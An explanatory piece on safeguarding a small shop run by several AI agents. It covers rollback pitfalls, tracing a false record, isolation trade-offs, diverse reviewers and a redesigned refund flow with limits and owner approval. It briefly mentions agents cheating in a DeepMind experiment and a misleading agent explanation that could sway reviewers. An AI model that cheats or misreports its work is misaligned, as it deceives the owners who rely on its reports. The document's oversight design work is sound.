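If a program restores an agent's files to an earlier state but not its context (the text the model works from), the agent may treat work that no longer exists as finished. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps a memory of earlier attempts that the agent can use when it tries again.

But restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo its actions in outside systems. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money and whose software then restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent repeats the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank accepts a second payment. The paper cites a study that found no built-in protection against repeated actions in three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and Google ADK. The shop can avoid the problem by building each refund's label from the order and the email and storing it with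 the broker, where restoring Billing can't change it.

Rollback can also damage other agents' work. *ACRFence* lists reports that Cursor's undo function reverted the work of unrelated agents, and one report that single-use tokens reappeared after a system was restored from a saved copy. An owner who restores a machine should therefore check which credentials were restored with it.

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) gives an exact test, backed by computer-checked proofs, of whether a restore is safe. The test uses the record of a run to determine which past requests and permissions the restored agent must account for. It needs a complete record and a full statement of the rules, which a small shop is unlikely to have.

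Rollback tools are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 27, or 6%, offered any kind of rollback. That count includes restoring a stored fact, undoing part of a task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, and the last is the rarest. The survey dates from June 2026, so it misses the newest systems, but an owner shouldn't expect a ready-made product to reverse a wrong refund.

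### Tracing a false claim

Correcting Triage's record doesn't correct everything that relied on it. To find the rest, the owner can repeat one step until it adds nothing new:

- T₀ is the false claim.
- Tₖ₊₁ is Tₖ plus every message, record and action that used something in Tₖ.

In the original shop, the first step reveals the altered order and the note in the mailbox. The second reveals the $1,050 payment and the weekly summary. If Coder changed prices because of the summary, the third reveals that change, and the fourth reveals the orders customers placed at the wrong prices. The owner should pause the agents before repairing any of this, or they may keep producing errors from uncorrected records.

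The trace would miss the second customer's failed $600 refund because that request never used the false claim. The refund failed because the mistaken payment had left only $450 of the daily limit. The trace could find it only if the log also tracked the remaining limit, listing each payment that reduced it and each request it blocked.

It is also hard to know which of the things an agent read affected its output. A model can list its sources but may leave some out. It is safer to assume that the agent used everything it had read, but then one false note among the 50 that Reporter reads in a week would mean flagging the whole summary. Shorter sessions make tracing more precise. If Billing handles each refund in a new session with only the relevant request, a false request would mean flagging just one payment.

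### What isolation costs

Each barrier also keeps out useful information. If Triage can't see Coder's messages, it may tell customers that the website is working while Coder is repairing it. The agents in Anthropic's proof project needed a shared record for the same reason, and kept one while working on separate machines. A status page would be enough for the shop, with each entry showing its author and disappearing after a day unless the author renews it.

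Having fewer readers also means fewer chances to notice a mistake. In the earlier calculation with a spread number of 0.9, a false note with three readers misled an average of 1.3 other agents. If Billing is the only reader, the average falls to 0.3. But if each reader has an independent 20% chance of spotting and reporting the error, the chance that anyone reports it falls from 49% with three readers to 20% with one.

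The shop can get some of both benefits by letting Reporter read the refund requests without acting on them. Reporter's only other power would be to mark a request as doubtful, which would hold the payment until the owner reviewed it. The agents that objected to cheating in DeepMind's experiment had no such power. Reporter would sometimes mark a valid request, but a short delay to a refund does much less harm than a wrong payment.

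A second agent is a weaker check if it runs on the same model or reads Triage's note instead of the email. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a summary of Cursor's methods, describes giving several reviewers different information about the same work. One sees the full record of what the agent did, another only the result, and another only the code. This can stop one misleading explanation from persuading every reviewer, but it doesn't remove errors that come from the model itself. The proof project had a better second check in Lean, which doesn't use a language model. For refunds, the few lines of code that read "105.0" serve the same purpose, though they cover far less of the task.

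### The shop after the redesign

With these changes, the shop's four agents share much less than they did.

| Shared before | After the redesign | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | A container for each agent, with limits, and a test shop for Coder | The computer |
| Repository | A separate branch and working copy for Coder, tests before merging, and the owner's approval for price changes | The main branch |
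| Mailbox | An address for each agent, refund requests in a fixed format, and a quarantine | The email archive and the status page |
| Daily refund limit of $1,500 | At most $1,000 for automatic refunds, which leaves at least $500 for those the owner approves | The $1,500 limit |

On Monday the customer's email arrives, and the server puts a copy in the archive. Triage misreads "105.0" and requests $1,050. The checking program finds 105 in the quoted words, holds the request and shows the owner the email with both figures. The owner corrects the amount, and Billing pays $105. That leaves $1,395 of the daily limit, so the second customer gets the $600 refund once the owner approves it. If automatic refunds had used their full $1,000 that day, the $600 refund would have had to wait until the next morning.

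The code checks the number but not what the customer meant. Suppose a customer writes, "I paid $105 for this lamp and I love it", and Triage mistakes the message for a refund request. The amount, order and address all match, so Billing refunds the $105. A second model that reads only the email might notice that the customer didn't ask for a refund, but if it doesn't, the shop loses the money.
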